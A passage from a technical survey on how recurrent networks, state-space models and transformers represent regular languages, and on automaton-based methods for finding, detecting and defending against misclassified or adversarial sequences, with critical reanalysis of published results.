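4. The probabilities for an accepted and a rejected string must differ by at least 2ε. Once (1 − c)ʳ is below 2ε, nothing that came before the last r symbols can change the label.

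None of the seven Tomita languages qualifies. In the previous section's terms, a language qualifies exactly when every sufficiently long string is a synchronizing word for its minimal DFA. For Tomita-4, the critical pattern bbb is a synchronizing word, but a run of a's is not, because a DFA in state 4 stays there when it reads a's. A long run of a's is in the language on its own but not after bbb.

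The theorem is a strong constraint on strings of unlimited length, but it can be a very weak one on strings of ordinary length. If the network must be right at least 90% of the time, then ε = 0.4. With c = 0.01, only the last 23 symbols can matter. With c at one in a million, the limit is about 223,000 symbols. A network with stable regions and weak noise can therefore track Tomita-4 reliably over any length a test is likely to use. Ordinary digital hardware is also closer to the bounded-noise case, because its rounding errors have a limit.

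### States in trained networks

These theorems establish what is possible or necessary, but not what training produces. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on about 500 regular languages, which were defined by randomly generated regular expressions and had minimal DFAs with up to 14 states. Each network learned from 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. The researchers then trained a second classifier, the decoder, to predict the minimal DFA's state from the network's hidden vector.

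Decoding accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFA grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues therefore merged DFA states into "superstates", at each step combining the pair that improved decoding most. Merging always makes decoding easier because it leaves fewer states to distinguish, so they compared the results with random mergers. The chosen mergers worked clearly better, and usually only a few were needed to reach 90% accuracy. In a language of simplified e-mail addresses, for example, the first two states merged each matched a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the string.

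Michalenko and colleagues read this as evidence of a strong structural relationship between networks and automata. It also points to a weakness, because a network that actually merged two states of a minimal DFA could not classify every string correctly. If it merged states 2 and 3 of Tomita-4, it would have the same hidden vector after b and bb, and therefore after bb and bbb, so it would misclassify one of the last two strings. When a decoder confuses two states, either the decoder is inadequate or the network sometimes fails to distinguish them. The experiments don't settle which, though even a very flexible decoder never fitted its training data perfectly. They also don't test the networks under noise, so they show where the hidden vectors lie but not whether the updates return them there after a perturbation.

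Two later papers look at stability more directly, but in languages that no finite automaton recognises. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs and second-order RNNs on counter languages and on Dyck languages of correctly nested brackets. One counter language, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, requires equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings 41 to 500. They chose the rejected strings in three ways: at random, within an edit distance of a quarter of the string's length from an accepted string, or by breaking the rule as subtly as possible, as in aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ.

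As a control, Dave and colleagues left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the output layer. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ over ten runs, with the standard deviation.

| Network | Trained part | Random rejected strings | Nearby rejected strings | Subtle rejected strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | everything | 99.3 ± 0.3 | 90.2 ± 15.3 | 74.4 ± 13.2 |
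| LSTM | output layer only | 93.1 ± 2.5 | 78.6 ± 1.5 | 74.5 ± 0.7 |
| Second-order | everything | 99.3 ± 0.5 | 97.3 ± 0.4 | 82.1 ± 3.3 |
| Second-order | output layer only | 83.3 ± 0.0 | 69.7 ± 0.0 | 69.9 ± 0.1 |

With random rejected strings, an LSTM with an untrained recurrent part still scored 93%, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a network keeps the right states. With subtle rejected strings, training the whole LSTM did no better on average than training only the output layer. The second-order network did better and varied less between runs. Its standard deviation is always below 3 points according to the paper's text, but the paper's table includes values of 3.3 and 3.7.

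Dave and colleagues attribute the LSTM's trouble counting to the same attraction to fixed points that protects the states of a DFA. An LSTM can keep a count in its memory cell, but tanh compresses the count to between −1 and 1 before it reaches the output layer. If the cell adds 1 per symbol, the compressed values for 9 and 10 differ by less than 0.0000001, which is about the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the output layer cannot distinguish them. An update that erases small errors also erases small differences that carry information, so it works for a machine with a few well-separated states but not for one that counts without limit.

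*Bridging Neural and Symbolic Computation* (Dave, Kifer and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, concludes that recurrent networks trained under realistic conditions behave more like finite-state machines than like machines with a stack. This is fairly good news for regular languages, though it doesn't show that a network has found the right finite-state machine.

### Linear recurrent models and transformers

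The correction mechanism requires a nonlinear update. State space models, a newer family of recurrent models, update their hidden vector linearly:

h_next = A·h + B·x.

In some state-space models, such as S4, the matrices are fixed after training. In others, such as Mamba, parts of the update depend on the input. For a given string, both kinds have the same limitation. When the model reads a symbol, it multiplies the difference between two hidden vectors that stand for different states by a matrix A, and it multiplies any error in the hidden vector by the same A. If A shrinks errors in every direction, it also shrinks the distance between the states, and the model loses the information about which one it was in.

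Suppose a linear model stores whether the number of b's is even or odd as +1 or −1, and reverses the sign at each b. An error of 0.1 then keeps its size, and ten such errors that all push the state toward zero cancel the stored value. A sigmoid network with strong weights would correct each error before the next one arrived. Some languages avoid this problem. For "ends in b", the model can erase the old state at every symbol, so A can be zero and errors vanish with the old state. A nonlinear output layer can round a linear model's state to the nearest valid value, but this does not correct the value that the model carries forward.

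*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) analyses how changes to the input affect the output of state space models. If the parameters are fixed, the output error has a bound that depends on them, but if they vary with the input, the error can explode. The experiments used images, including CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that the models read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 0.031 per colour value reduced the final accuracy of all five normally trained models to below 0.5%. After training on attacked images, the best accuracy under the same attack was between 31% and 41%. Mamba was no better than the models with fixed parameters. These results show that small input errors can have large effects over long sequences, but they do not test whether a model keeps the states of an automaton, whose input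 symbols cannot change slightly as pixels can.

Transformers do not carry a hidden vector from symbol to symbol, so they may recognize a regular language without going through the automaton's states one at a time. For Tomita-4, a transformer could check at every position whether that symbol and the two before it are all b, then check whether this is true at any position. This shortcut helps under noise, because an error at one position does not put all later positions in the wrong state.

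It has a different weakness on long strings. An attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, divides a total weight of 1 among all positions. Suppose that it gives a position with bbb a score 5 points above every other position. The share of the weight on a single bbb is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + N − 1)

for a string of length N. This share is 83% at length 32 but only 13% at length 1,000. A later layer that was trained to expect a strong signal may therefore miss the pattern. The error grows with length even though there is no state in which errors could build up.

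Evidence from trained transformers is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove that it is the cause. Adriaensen and Maene's Parity transformers, for instance, made early mistakes on strings longer than their training strings. Dave and colleagues found in 2024 that small one-layer transformers stayed near 50% accuracy on two counter languages, even when the rejected strings were random, so these models had not learned even an approximate shortcut.

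### Changing the weights instead of the transitions

Zhang and colleagues limited their search to DFAs because a neural network can change in so many ways. For the weights, the size of the space is a weaker obstacle than it seems. The problem can be written as

maximise Σ L(x, w + v) over all v with |v| ≤ ρ,

where w is the list of all weights, v the change and ρ the largest permitted size of the change. The loss L is a smooth function of the weights, so its gradient g shows in which direction it rises fastest. To a first approximation, the worst change is v = ρ·g/|g|, and one gradient calculation finds it however many weights there are. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method from 2020, makes such a change at every training step and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed point. A DFA has far fewer possible changes but no gradient, which is why Zhang and colleagues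 had to relax its 0/1 matrices first.

Omlin and Giles had also analysed changed weights in 1996. In their noisy version of the construction, every weight not set to H or −H may have any value between −W and W. They derive conditions on W and H under which the states remain stable. They describe these values as random, but their derivation assumes the most harmful value for each weight, so the conditions also cover an adversary who controls only these weights. The conditions do not cover changes to the weights set to H or −H or to the biases.

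The worst weight change usually does not correspond to a transition substitution. Three changes to the Tomita-4 network with H = 8 show why.

A small change to a weight can leave the network's language unchanged. In state 2, the symbol a should switch on the neuron for state 1. If we lower the weight responsible from 8 to 6, that neuron reaches only 0.88 after the string ba, but it recovers on the next a. If a b follows instead, the neuron for state 2 reaches 0.96 and the network continues normally. A DFA has no equivalent, because every transition substitution redirects a transition completely.

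**A change that creates new states.** If we lower the same weight from 8 to 3, the neuron for state 1 stays off, and no state neuron is on after ba. The network still accepts ba, because the answer neuron receives its signal directly from the neuron for state 2. But it rejects every longer string that begins with ba. No single substitution in the four-state DFA has this effect. Redirecting the transition to state 4 would make the DFA reject ba too, and redirecting it to any other state would let it still accept baa.

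Now we restore that weight and make two smaller changes to the neuron for state 1. We lower the weight that sustains it while the network reads a's from 8 to 7, and its bias from −4 to −4.6. The neuron loses its high fixed point, but its value falls slowly, so the network accepts every run of up to 13 a's and rejects every longer run. A DFA needs at least 15 states to do the same, because it has to count the a's.

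The last change moves the parameters a Euclidean distance of about 1.2. Rewriting the network to encode the substitution 2a→3 would require moving them about 11.3. A search for the worst small change is therefore much more likely to find a slow failure like this one than a redirected transition.

A weight search may also fail to find the third change. If the strings in the sample are short, this change hardly alters the network's answers, so the loss barely changes. The loss can look flat until a fixed point disappears, and the gradient is little help in predicting this because a stable network shrinks the effect of each early step by a factor of about six per symbol. Results from a weight search therefore apply only to the lengths in the sample, much as a ranking of transitions by IoU applies only to one length limit.

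The damage is also harder to measure. Multiplying transition matrices gives the exact number of strings on which two DFAs disagree, but a network has no such matrices. One can compare the original and altered networks on sampled strings, or extract a DFA from each and compare those. Extraction could hide the changes of interest, since a method that allows only a few states could not represent a network that fails after 13 a's.

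## Using automata to find sequences that a network misclassifies

An extracted automaton can miss some of a network's failures, but it is much easier to search than the network itself. Several methods for finding misclassified strings therefore follow the same scheme:

1. Learn an automaton from the network.
2. Search the automaton for a suspicious string.
3. Run the network on that string.

If we know the string's true label, there are four possible outcomes.

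| Automaton's label | Network's label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | a real error, which the automaton shares |
| wrong | right | a flaw in the automaton |
| right | wrong | a real error, which the automaton does not share |
| right | right | no error |

Hong and colleagues' register-automaton checker applies this scheme to sequences of numbers. Some methods look for strings on which the automaton breaks a known rule, so they mainly find errors that the automaton shares with the network. Others look for strings that the automaton and the network label differently, in which case either may be wrong.

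### Disagreements between the automaton and the network

Weiss and colleagues look for disagreements between the DFA that L* proposes and their coarse automaton, whose states are regions of hidden vectors. Their method explores the two in parallel, one symbol at a time, and records which DFA state corresponds to each region. A conflict occurs when one region corresponds to two different DFA states.

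Suppose L* has proposed the correct DFA for Tomita-4, and the network's hidden vectors after b and after bb fall in the same region. The DFA is in state 2 after b and in state 3 after bb, so the region corresponds to both. The method picks a continuation that separates the two states, such as b, and runs the network on bb and bbb. There are two possibilities:

- The network accepts bb and rejects bbb, as the DFA does. The region was too coarse, and the method splits it.
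- The network and the DFA disagree on at least one of the two strings. L* receives that string as a counterexample.

In the second case, the proposed DFA is correct, so the network misclassifies the counterexample. Earlier proposals are usually wrong, and a counterexample may only reveal a mistake in the proposed DFA.

Each split normally adds one region, but the first can create up to 1,024 because the method starts with only one region and could otherwise accept a tiny, wrong DFA. Weiss and colleagues always return the shortest counterexample available, since long ones often made the DFA grow without improving it much.

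Weiss and colleagues applied the method to three networks that had perfect scores on 20,000 to 40,000 training strings and on 2,000 test strings. The first network recognised simple e-mail addresses. The second recognised strings with the digits 1 to 5 in order and lowercase letters scattered among them. The third recognised comma-separated lists in brackets. They print the counterexamples with the network's label and the true label, so we can count the real errors.

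| Language | Network | Counterexamples found | Misclassified by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | LSTM | 7 | 3 |
| Digits in order | LSTM | 14 | 5 |
| Lists | GRU | 13 | 9 |

The network misclassified 17 of the 34 strings on which it and the proposed DFA disagreed. The DFA was wrong on the other 17, so a disagreement alone is weak evidence that the network made an error.

The digit language shows how the two kinds of counterexample can alternate. L* proposed the correct DFA after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found aca11, which the network accepts although the digits 2 to 5 are missing. L* then had to change its DFA to match the network's error, and it generalised too far. Later counterexamples included dnm11, which the network correctly rejects. Someone who already has the true DFA could skip the learning and only compare that DFA with the network.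 Every counterexample would then be a real error.

Some of these errors lie at the boundary of the language. The e-mail network accepts `2hs.net`, which needs only an @ after the 2 to become a valid address. The network's label stays the same where the true label changes, as with the stubborn model described earlier. In contrast, `aca11` is four edits from the nearest string in its language. Weiss and colleagues call all these misclassified strings adversarial inputs, but their search doesn't start from a correctly classified string or limit the number of edits, so it tests correctness more than robustness.

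Random sampling was much less effective than the automaton-based search at finding counterexamples. On the e-mail network, it found none in 400 seconds, while the search found its first misclassified string within a few seconds. Weiss and colleagues also compared the two methods on balanced parentheses, a language that no DFA can recognise at every depth of nesting. With each new counterexample, L* learned one more level of nesting. In 400 seconds, the search reached depth 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM, while random sampling reached depths 2 and 3. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts, although the GRU correctly classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings.

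The method extracted the correct DFA from seven GRUs trained on the Tomita grammars, taking under two seconds for each. Extracting the correct DFA does not prove that a GRU makes no errors. The GRU trained on Tomita-6 misclassified at least one of its validation strings (its accuracy was 99.94%), yet the method accepted the correct DFA as equivalent to it.

The opposite problem occurs with networks that have learned something complicated. For the e-mail network, L* produced a 134-state DFA with close to random accuracy on the training set before time ran out. An automaton this poor makes the search for misclassified strings slower and less complete, but the three strings it found are still real errors, because the network itself mislabeled them.

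### Checking the automaton against a stated property

Much of the effort in searching for disagreements goes into details of the network that may not matter to the user. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, instead start from a rule that the network must satisfy. Their paper extends *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

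The rule is a DFA, and the test is whether the DFA accepts every string that the network accepts. The DFA doesn't have to describe the whole language. For example, valid XML documents do not form a regular language, but a DFA can still check that every opening tag has a closing tag somewhere after it. To look for false rejections instead of false acceptances, one swaps the network's two labels and uses the complement of the language that the network should accept.

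The procedure combines learning and checking:

1. L* proposes a DFA for the network.
2. The checker looks for a string that the proposed DFA accepts and the rule forbids.
3. If there is one, the procedure runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string too, the error is real and the search ends. Otherwise the string goes to L* as a counterexample, and L* makes a new proposal.
4. If there is no such string, the procedure draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the proposed DFA rejects. If it finds one, L* makes a new proposal. If it finds none, it reports that the network satisfies the rule.

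We can apply these steps to Tomita-4, whose rule is "reject every string that contains bbb". Suppose the network does not retain the pattern after it reads an a, so L* proposes the four-state DFA with 4a→1 instead of 4a→4. The checker runs this DFA and the correct one on the same symbols and records the pair of states, as in the calculation of IoU. The pairs for bbba are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (1, 4). In the last pair the proposed DFA accepts and the correct one rejects, so bbba is the shortest suspicious string. There are at most 16 pairs, so the search is almost instant. The procedure then runs the network on bbba to check whether it accepts the string.

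Reading another a in the pair (1, 4) leads back to the same pair, so the proposed DFA wrongly accepts not only bbba but also bbbaa, bbbaaa and so on. The loop ba also returns to this pair, which adds bbbaba, bbbababa and longer strings. Repeating a loop therefore turns one error into an infinite family of predicted errors. The pattern also suggests that reading an a erases the network's record of bbb. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* calls such patterns "faulty flows".

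Each infinite family is a prediction about the network, and its strings can't all be tested. The altered Tomita-4 network in the previous section accepts every run of up to 13 a's and rejects longer runs. If a tester tried ten repetitions on a similar network, the results would fit the loop, but the prediction would still fail at 14. Any report of an infinite family should therefore include the number of repetitions tested.

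Khmelnitsky and colleagues compare their procedure with two simpler ones. The first, statistical model checking, runs the network on random strings and checks each accepted string against the rule. The number of strings is

n = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest error probability that the user will tolerate and γ is the permitted chance that the test misleads. With both at 0.05, the test needs 738 strings. If ε falls to 0.001, it needs about 1.8 million. Random testing is therefore expensive for rare errors. It also returns strings as long as the ones it happens to draw, and a single long string says little about the cause of the error.

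The second procedure, a baseline, extracts a complete automaton before checking it. This can waste time, because an early, rough automaton may already reveal a real error in the network. As published, the procedure also reports any violation by the automaton without running the network, so it would count a flaw in the automaton as an error of the network.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2020) concluded from their experiments that combining learning and checking has advantages over both baselines, and they reported that the combined procedure finds small counterexamples fast. This fits how the procedure works, since the checker can look for short paths and stop at the first confirmed error. The advantage is smaller when the procedure finds no violation, because its final answer then relies on random strings, as statistical model checking does, and an error rarer than ε can easily remain.

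### Perturbing inputs where the weights become zero

Neither method so far handles sequences in which each step consists of real numbers, such as the changing position of a car. *Efficient Adversarial Sequence Generation for RNN with Symbolic Weighted Finite Automata* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2022) handles these with an automaton that keeps a weight for every state instead of being in just one. For each input, the automaton multiplies the list of weights by a matrix, and a last matrix turns the final weights into a score for each class. The automaton is "symbolic" because the matrix entries can be functions of the input number.

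To build the automaton, Ma and colleagues group the network's hidden vectors by the classes the network would predict from them and by its confidence in those classes. They group the inputs by cutting the range of each input value, 0 to 1, into T equal intervals, so an input with three values falls into one of T³ blocks. They choose T so that an interval is no wider than the average change from one step of the sequence to the next, which should make moving a value by one interval hard to notice. For each block, they count how often it led from one group of hidden vectors to another, and these frequencies form the matrix.

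The attack searches for points where all the weights become zero. For example, suppose we estimate A_b for Tomita-4 from recorded runs in which bbb never occurs. The third row, which holds the transitions on b from state 3, then contains only zeros. After bb, all the weight is on state 3, so another b changes the weights to (0, 0, 0, 0), and they stay at zero whatever follows.

The attack has four steps:

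1. Find the positions in the sequence where a change can lead to all-zero weights.
2. Move the input at those positions by one, two or three blocks, preferring directions in which the blocks contain few recorded inputs.
3. Keep the altered sequence if the automaton's weights become zero.
4. Draw random numbers from the chosen blocks to get a concrete sequence.

The last step only turns blocks into numbers. The published algorithm doesn't run the network on the resulting sequences, because Ma and colleagues assume that most of them will succeed. They must have run the network to measure success in their experiments, but anyone who uses the published algorithm would have to add that check.

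Ma and colleagues report an improvement of 112.92% and a speed-up of 1.44 times over NewtonFool, a gradient-based attack. Both figures come from one data set of 30,000 simulated drives, which an LSTM has to classify as turning left, turning right or going straight.

| Size of change | Success, automaton | Success, NewtonFool | Time, automaton | Time, NewtonFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20.52% | 11.33% | 39.94 s | 42.25 s |
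| 2 units | 34.36% | 17.66% | 20.42 s | 26.85 s |
| 3 units | 53.72% | 25.23% | 18.55 s | 26.70 s |

The 112.92% is the relative increase from 25.23% to 53.72%, or about 28 percentage points. The speed-up of 1.44 comes from the same row, and the speed-up for a change of one unit is only 1.06. The times behind these speed-ups exclude extraction, which took 421.5 seconds. If they are times per adversarial sequence, the time saved makes up for extraction after 52 sequences for a change of three units and after 183 for a change of one unit.

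Two other baselines, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), did even worse, and their results cast some doubt on the comparison. FGSM takes one step in the direction that increases the loss, and PGD takes several smaller steps. PGD is normally the stronger attack, but it succeeded in 3.8% of cases at ten units, compared with 21.66% for FGSM, which suggests poor tuning. Ma and colleagues also describe the units as unified, although a unit was 0.006 for FGSM and PGD and 0.01 for NewtonFool.

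The automaton was also a fairly rough approximation of the network. On the driving data, the LSTM classified 97% of the test sequences correctly and the automaton 79%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 18%. Ma and colleagues extracted automata for four more data sets but report no attacks on them. In their slides, they name the need for more data sets and the method's poor fit for tasks with many classes as drawbacks.

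All-zero weights mark inputs that the extracted automaton doesn't cover, and such inputs need not involve a critical state. In the Tomita-4 example, the missing transition matters because it leads to the absorbing state. But if the recorded runs contained bbb and never continued it with an a, the weights would become zero on bbba even if the network handled that string correctly. State 1, the most critical state by IoU, would almost never produce zeros, since every run starts there. The first factor in the importance formula is how often strings use a transition, so a transition that no recorded run uses has zero importance under the distribution of those runs.

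Inputs outside the recorded data may still be a good place to look for errors, because the network was probably trained on few like them. Ma and colleagues write that sequences with all-zero weights were more fragile, but they don't report the success rate of equally large changes at random positions. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the success comes from the zero weights.

### Searching hidden vectors without an automaton

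An attacker with access to the network's weights can also skip the automaton. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, use gradients to look for inputs that push the hidden vectors into unusual combinations. In an LSTM, the new hidden vector h_t normally rises with the previous one, h_t−1, and with the memory cell c_t. The search therefore tries to increase

h_t−1 + c_t − h_t,

summed over the layers of the network. This raises the first two quantities while lowering the third, against their normal relationship. A second term rewards inputs that bring hidden values into ranges that earlier tests have not covered. For text, the method moves a word's vector along the gradient until a different word is closest, then substitutes that word.

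On an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits, the search found adversarial inputs for 348 of 500 images, or 69.6%. Guo and colleagues compare this with 3.15% for testRNN, which changes inputs without following a gradient. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the testRNN figure is 63 successes among 2,000 altered images made from 500 originals. It also comes from the testRNN paper, which used a different implementation of the network. Even if all 63 successes came from different originals, the rate per original would be 12.6%, still far below 69.6%.

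The results on a spelling corrector are less clear. *RNN-Test* made the corrector's output worse for up to 76.39% of the sentences, but random replacements did so for 64.58%, so most of the effect doesn't require a search. The test also has an oracle problem, because changing a letter in a misspelled word can change the right correction. A lower score may then reflect a change in the right answer instead of an error by the network.

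*RNN-Test* needs no faithful surrogate, and it works for speech recognition and language modelling, where a small DFA is unlikely to exist. But it produces one input at a time and doesn't identify a loop or state that would explain the failure. The property-directed method needs only the network's labels, and it can turn one error into a family of misclassified sequences. None of these papers compares gradient search with automaton-guided search on networks trained on a known regular language, although the true DFA would supply the correct labels for both.

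### Do important transitions predict where a network fails?

These attacks choose strings for which the automaton's output differs from the network's, the automaton breaks a rule, or the automaton has no data. None of them uses transition importance. It would be natural to attack the network with strings that use the transitions Zhang and colleagues rank as most important, but there seems to be no published test of whether this works.

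The closest recent work, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), studies AI agents rather than sequence classifiers. It builds state machines from recorded runs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. Each state is a type of action, such as searching or editing a file, and the machines have 7 to 43 states. Cho and colleagues use features of each state to predict which runs will fail. In the best case, their predictor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time. This result doesn't show that transition importance has any predictive value, because transition importance is computed from the DFA alone, whereas their predictor learns from runs whose outcomes are known.

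However, the relationship may be weak, because importance measures how much damage a wrong transition would do, not how likely the network is to get it wrong. The two may even be negatively related, because training includes more examples of the transitions that strings use often. On a random string of length 5, the Tomita-4 DFA reads on average about 2.9 symbols in state 1 and only 0.5 in state 3. State 1 is the most critical state, but training includes almost six times as many examples of its transitions as of state 3's. For random inputs, the expected number of errors depends on both the damage and the likelihood of a wrong transition. The likelihood may matter more for an attacker, who needs only one misclassified string.

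In the digit language, the network wrongly accepts aca11 and blw11 but correctly rejects dnm11. No single transition substitution in the true DFA could produce this pattern. Redirecting a transition for the digit 1 would affect all three strings alike. Redirecting a transition for one letter could explain aca11 or blw11, but not both, because they have no letter in common. The network distinguishes between letters that the true DFA treats identically, and a ranking of that DFA's transitions contains no information about these distinctions.

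One could test the idea with the suffixes from the L* table, which distinguish all four states of Tomita-4. To test the transition 2a with the prefix bab, which ends in state 2, one would first run the network on bab, babb and babbb. If it accepts the first two and rejects the third, it has treated the prefix correctly. One would then run it on baba, babab and bababb, all of which are in the language. If it rejects only bababb, it has behaved as if 2a led to state 2. Repeating this for every transition with many prefixes would give failure rates to compare with the ranking by IoU at the same string lengths. Tomita-4 has only five transitions that can be redirected under Zhang and colleagues' rules, so a convincing test would need many larger machines, such as those in the MLRegTest benchmark.

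## Using automata to detect, repair and certify

A defender can use an automaton to flag suspicious inputs, filter inputs before classification, guide a network's training, or replace the network. Anyone who has the true DFA needs none of this, because running it on a string gives the correct label. Most of these methods are therefore meant for tasks where nobody has a true DFA, such as detecting malware or classifying film reviews.

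### Detecting attacks from the network's path

In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) extract an automaton with probabilistic transitions and use it to judge how far to trust a network's answer.

1. They run the network on the training texts and sort its hidden vectors into clusters with k-means. Each text becomes a sequence of clusters that ends with the text's label.
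2. They arrange these sequences in a tree and merge two nodes if both end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for everything that follows.
3. For a new text, they follow its clusters through the resulting automaton and compute the probability of reaching each label from the last state.
4. They divide the probability of the label that the network chose by the probability of all other labels, and flag the text if this ratio is below a threshold.

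For one positive film review, the automaton gives "positive" a probability of 0.846 and "negative" 0.154, a ratio of about 5.5. Dong and colleagues expect lower ratios for adversarial texts, because attackers usually change a text just enough to cross the network's decision boundary.

The tests used sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and short IMDB reviews. The TextBugger attack, which replaces important words with synonyms, produced an adversarial version of each test review. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

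| Clusters | Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes, GRU | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, GRU | States in the IMDB automaton (GRU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 46 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 46 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 567 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1,505 |

Dong and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.85 and 0.93 for the two data sets, but these are averages at the best number of clusters. The averages over all five rows are 0.79 and 0.87. Dong and colleagues also say they drew 1,000 ordinary texts for each test, although their IMDB test set has only 933.

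A detector with an AUC of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. For example, it might catch 85% of attacks but wrongly flag 15% of ordinary texts. If one text in 100 is an attack, only about one flag in 18 would be correct. Dong and colleagues also don't compare their ratio with the network's own confidence, which should fall near the decision boundary too, so it is unclear how much the automaton adds.

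The automaton reads only the network's clusters, not the text, so it can miss some errors. Suppose a Tomita-4 network has one cluster per state, and on bbb the third b wrongly moves it to the cluster for state 1. Its path is then 2, 3, 1, the same as for bba, which it correctly accepts. The two strings have the same ratio, so no threshold can separate the error from the correct answer.

The ratio can also make correct answers look suspicious, because it measures which label the automaton would eventually reach if the string continued. Suppose training strings for Tomita-4 end with probability 0.1 after each symbol and otherwise continue with a or b equally often. From state 3, the chance of ending in acceptance is only 0.39, since another b leads to rejection. A correctly accepted string such as abb therefore has a ratio of 0.64.

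An attacker who knows the detector could probably evade it by continuing to edit after the label flips, until the ratio passes the threshold. The extra edits would make the text less like the original, so the detector may still make attacks harder. The experiment doesn't measure how much harder, because TextBugger was not adapted to evade the detector.

### Abstract state models for testing

In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) build a similar model to find defects before the network is deployed. They first reduce the hidden vectors to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then divide each dimension into equal intervals, which splits the space into cells, and treat each cell as an abstract state. Three dimensions with ten intervals each give 1,000 states. The model includes a transition from one state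 to another if some recorded run makes that move, and the transition probabilities are calculated from how often each move occurs under different inputs.

The model provides five measures of how much of the network's behaviour a set of tests covers, two for states and three for transitions. Du and colleagues use them to test a speech recogniser. Their tool repeatedly alters a recording, for example by adding background noise or changing the volume. If the transcript then differs greatly from the expected one, the tool reports a defect. If it doesn't, but the altered recording increases coverage, the tool keeps that recording for further changes.

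Coverage of this kind shows where tests are missing. If no Tomita-4 test continues bbb with an a, a transition is left uncovered, and the missing test could reveal a network that fails to retain the pattern. But a test can take a transition without revealing an error there, so full coverage doesn't show that a network is correct.

*DeepStellar*, the 2019 successor to *DeepCruiser*, extracts a Markov chain and uses the grid cells directly as its states. Dong and colleagues object that such a model doesn't generalise over the order in which a network visits its clusters. Their automaton can keep two states for one cluster if what happens next depends on how the network got there. However, a detector that only compares paths through grid cells would have the same weakness as Dong and colleagues' detector, because an attack that keeps the network in frequently visited cells looks normal.

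### Keeping only the critical behaviour

Malware detectors often classify the sequence of system calls that a program makes. An attacker cannot freely delete calls without breaking the malware, but can insert irrelevant ones. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, defend against this by discarding calls that do not belong to a critical behaviour unit.

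A unit is a short run of at least three related calls that helps to distinguish malware from harmless programs. For example, "open, read, close" is a unit for accessing a file. Zhan and colleagues train a model on unaltered sequences to find the most informative runs. They then look for each unit in a new sequence, allowing other calls between its parts, and filter out calls that don't belong to any unit found. If the units are D-C-H and B-G-A, the filter reduces D-E-B-G-E-C-H-A to D-B-G-C-H-A. A transformer classifies the filtered sequence.

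Inserting calls can create new units but can never remove existing ones. A unit therefore behaves like the critical pattern abab in Tomita-7, whose symbols need not be adjacent, unlike those of bbb in Tomita-4. The filter is sound only if insertions don't change the true label, which is a reasonable assumption for malware.

The main test used records of calls by Android apps from 2019. A generative model produced harmless-looking fragments, which the attack inserted at random positions. In the table, recall is the share of malicious sequences that the detector finds, and the F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

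| Detector | F1, 5% inserted | F1, 20% inserted | F1, 40% inserted | Recall, 40% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.961 | 0.883 | 0.753 | 0.607 |
| Transformer | 0.968 | 0.901 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Training on attacked sequences | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.850 | 0.771 |
| GuardOL (counts critical calls) | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0.911 | 0.895 |
| Critical behaviour units | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.902 |

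The unit-based detector scores 0.983 without insertions. At 40% insertions, the LSTM misses 39% of malicious sequences, while the unit-based detector misses about 10%. Much of the benefit comes from the filter, since putting it in front of the LSTM raises the LSTM's score at that level from 0.753 to 0.870.

Zhan and colleagues write that their detector's score falls the least as insertions increase, but in this table GuardOL's score falls less. It drops by 0.022 between 5% and 40% insertions, compared with 0.048 for the unit-based detector. GuardOL counts how often each critical call occurs and ignores the order, so picking out the right calls seems to matter more for robustness than modelling their sequence, although modelling the sequence does improve the score.

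The tested attack was also weaker than the one in Zhan and colleagues' threat model, because it used only insertions, while the threat model also lets the attacker replace calls with others that do the same job. An attacker who learned the units could insert whole units typical of harmless programs, and the filter would keep them. Ordinary changes in software were already a problem for the detector, whose F1 score averaged 0.719 when it was trained on apps from 2013 and tested on whole apps from the following four years.

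### Learning transitions instead of whole strings

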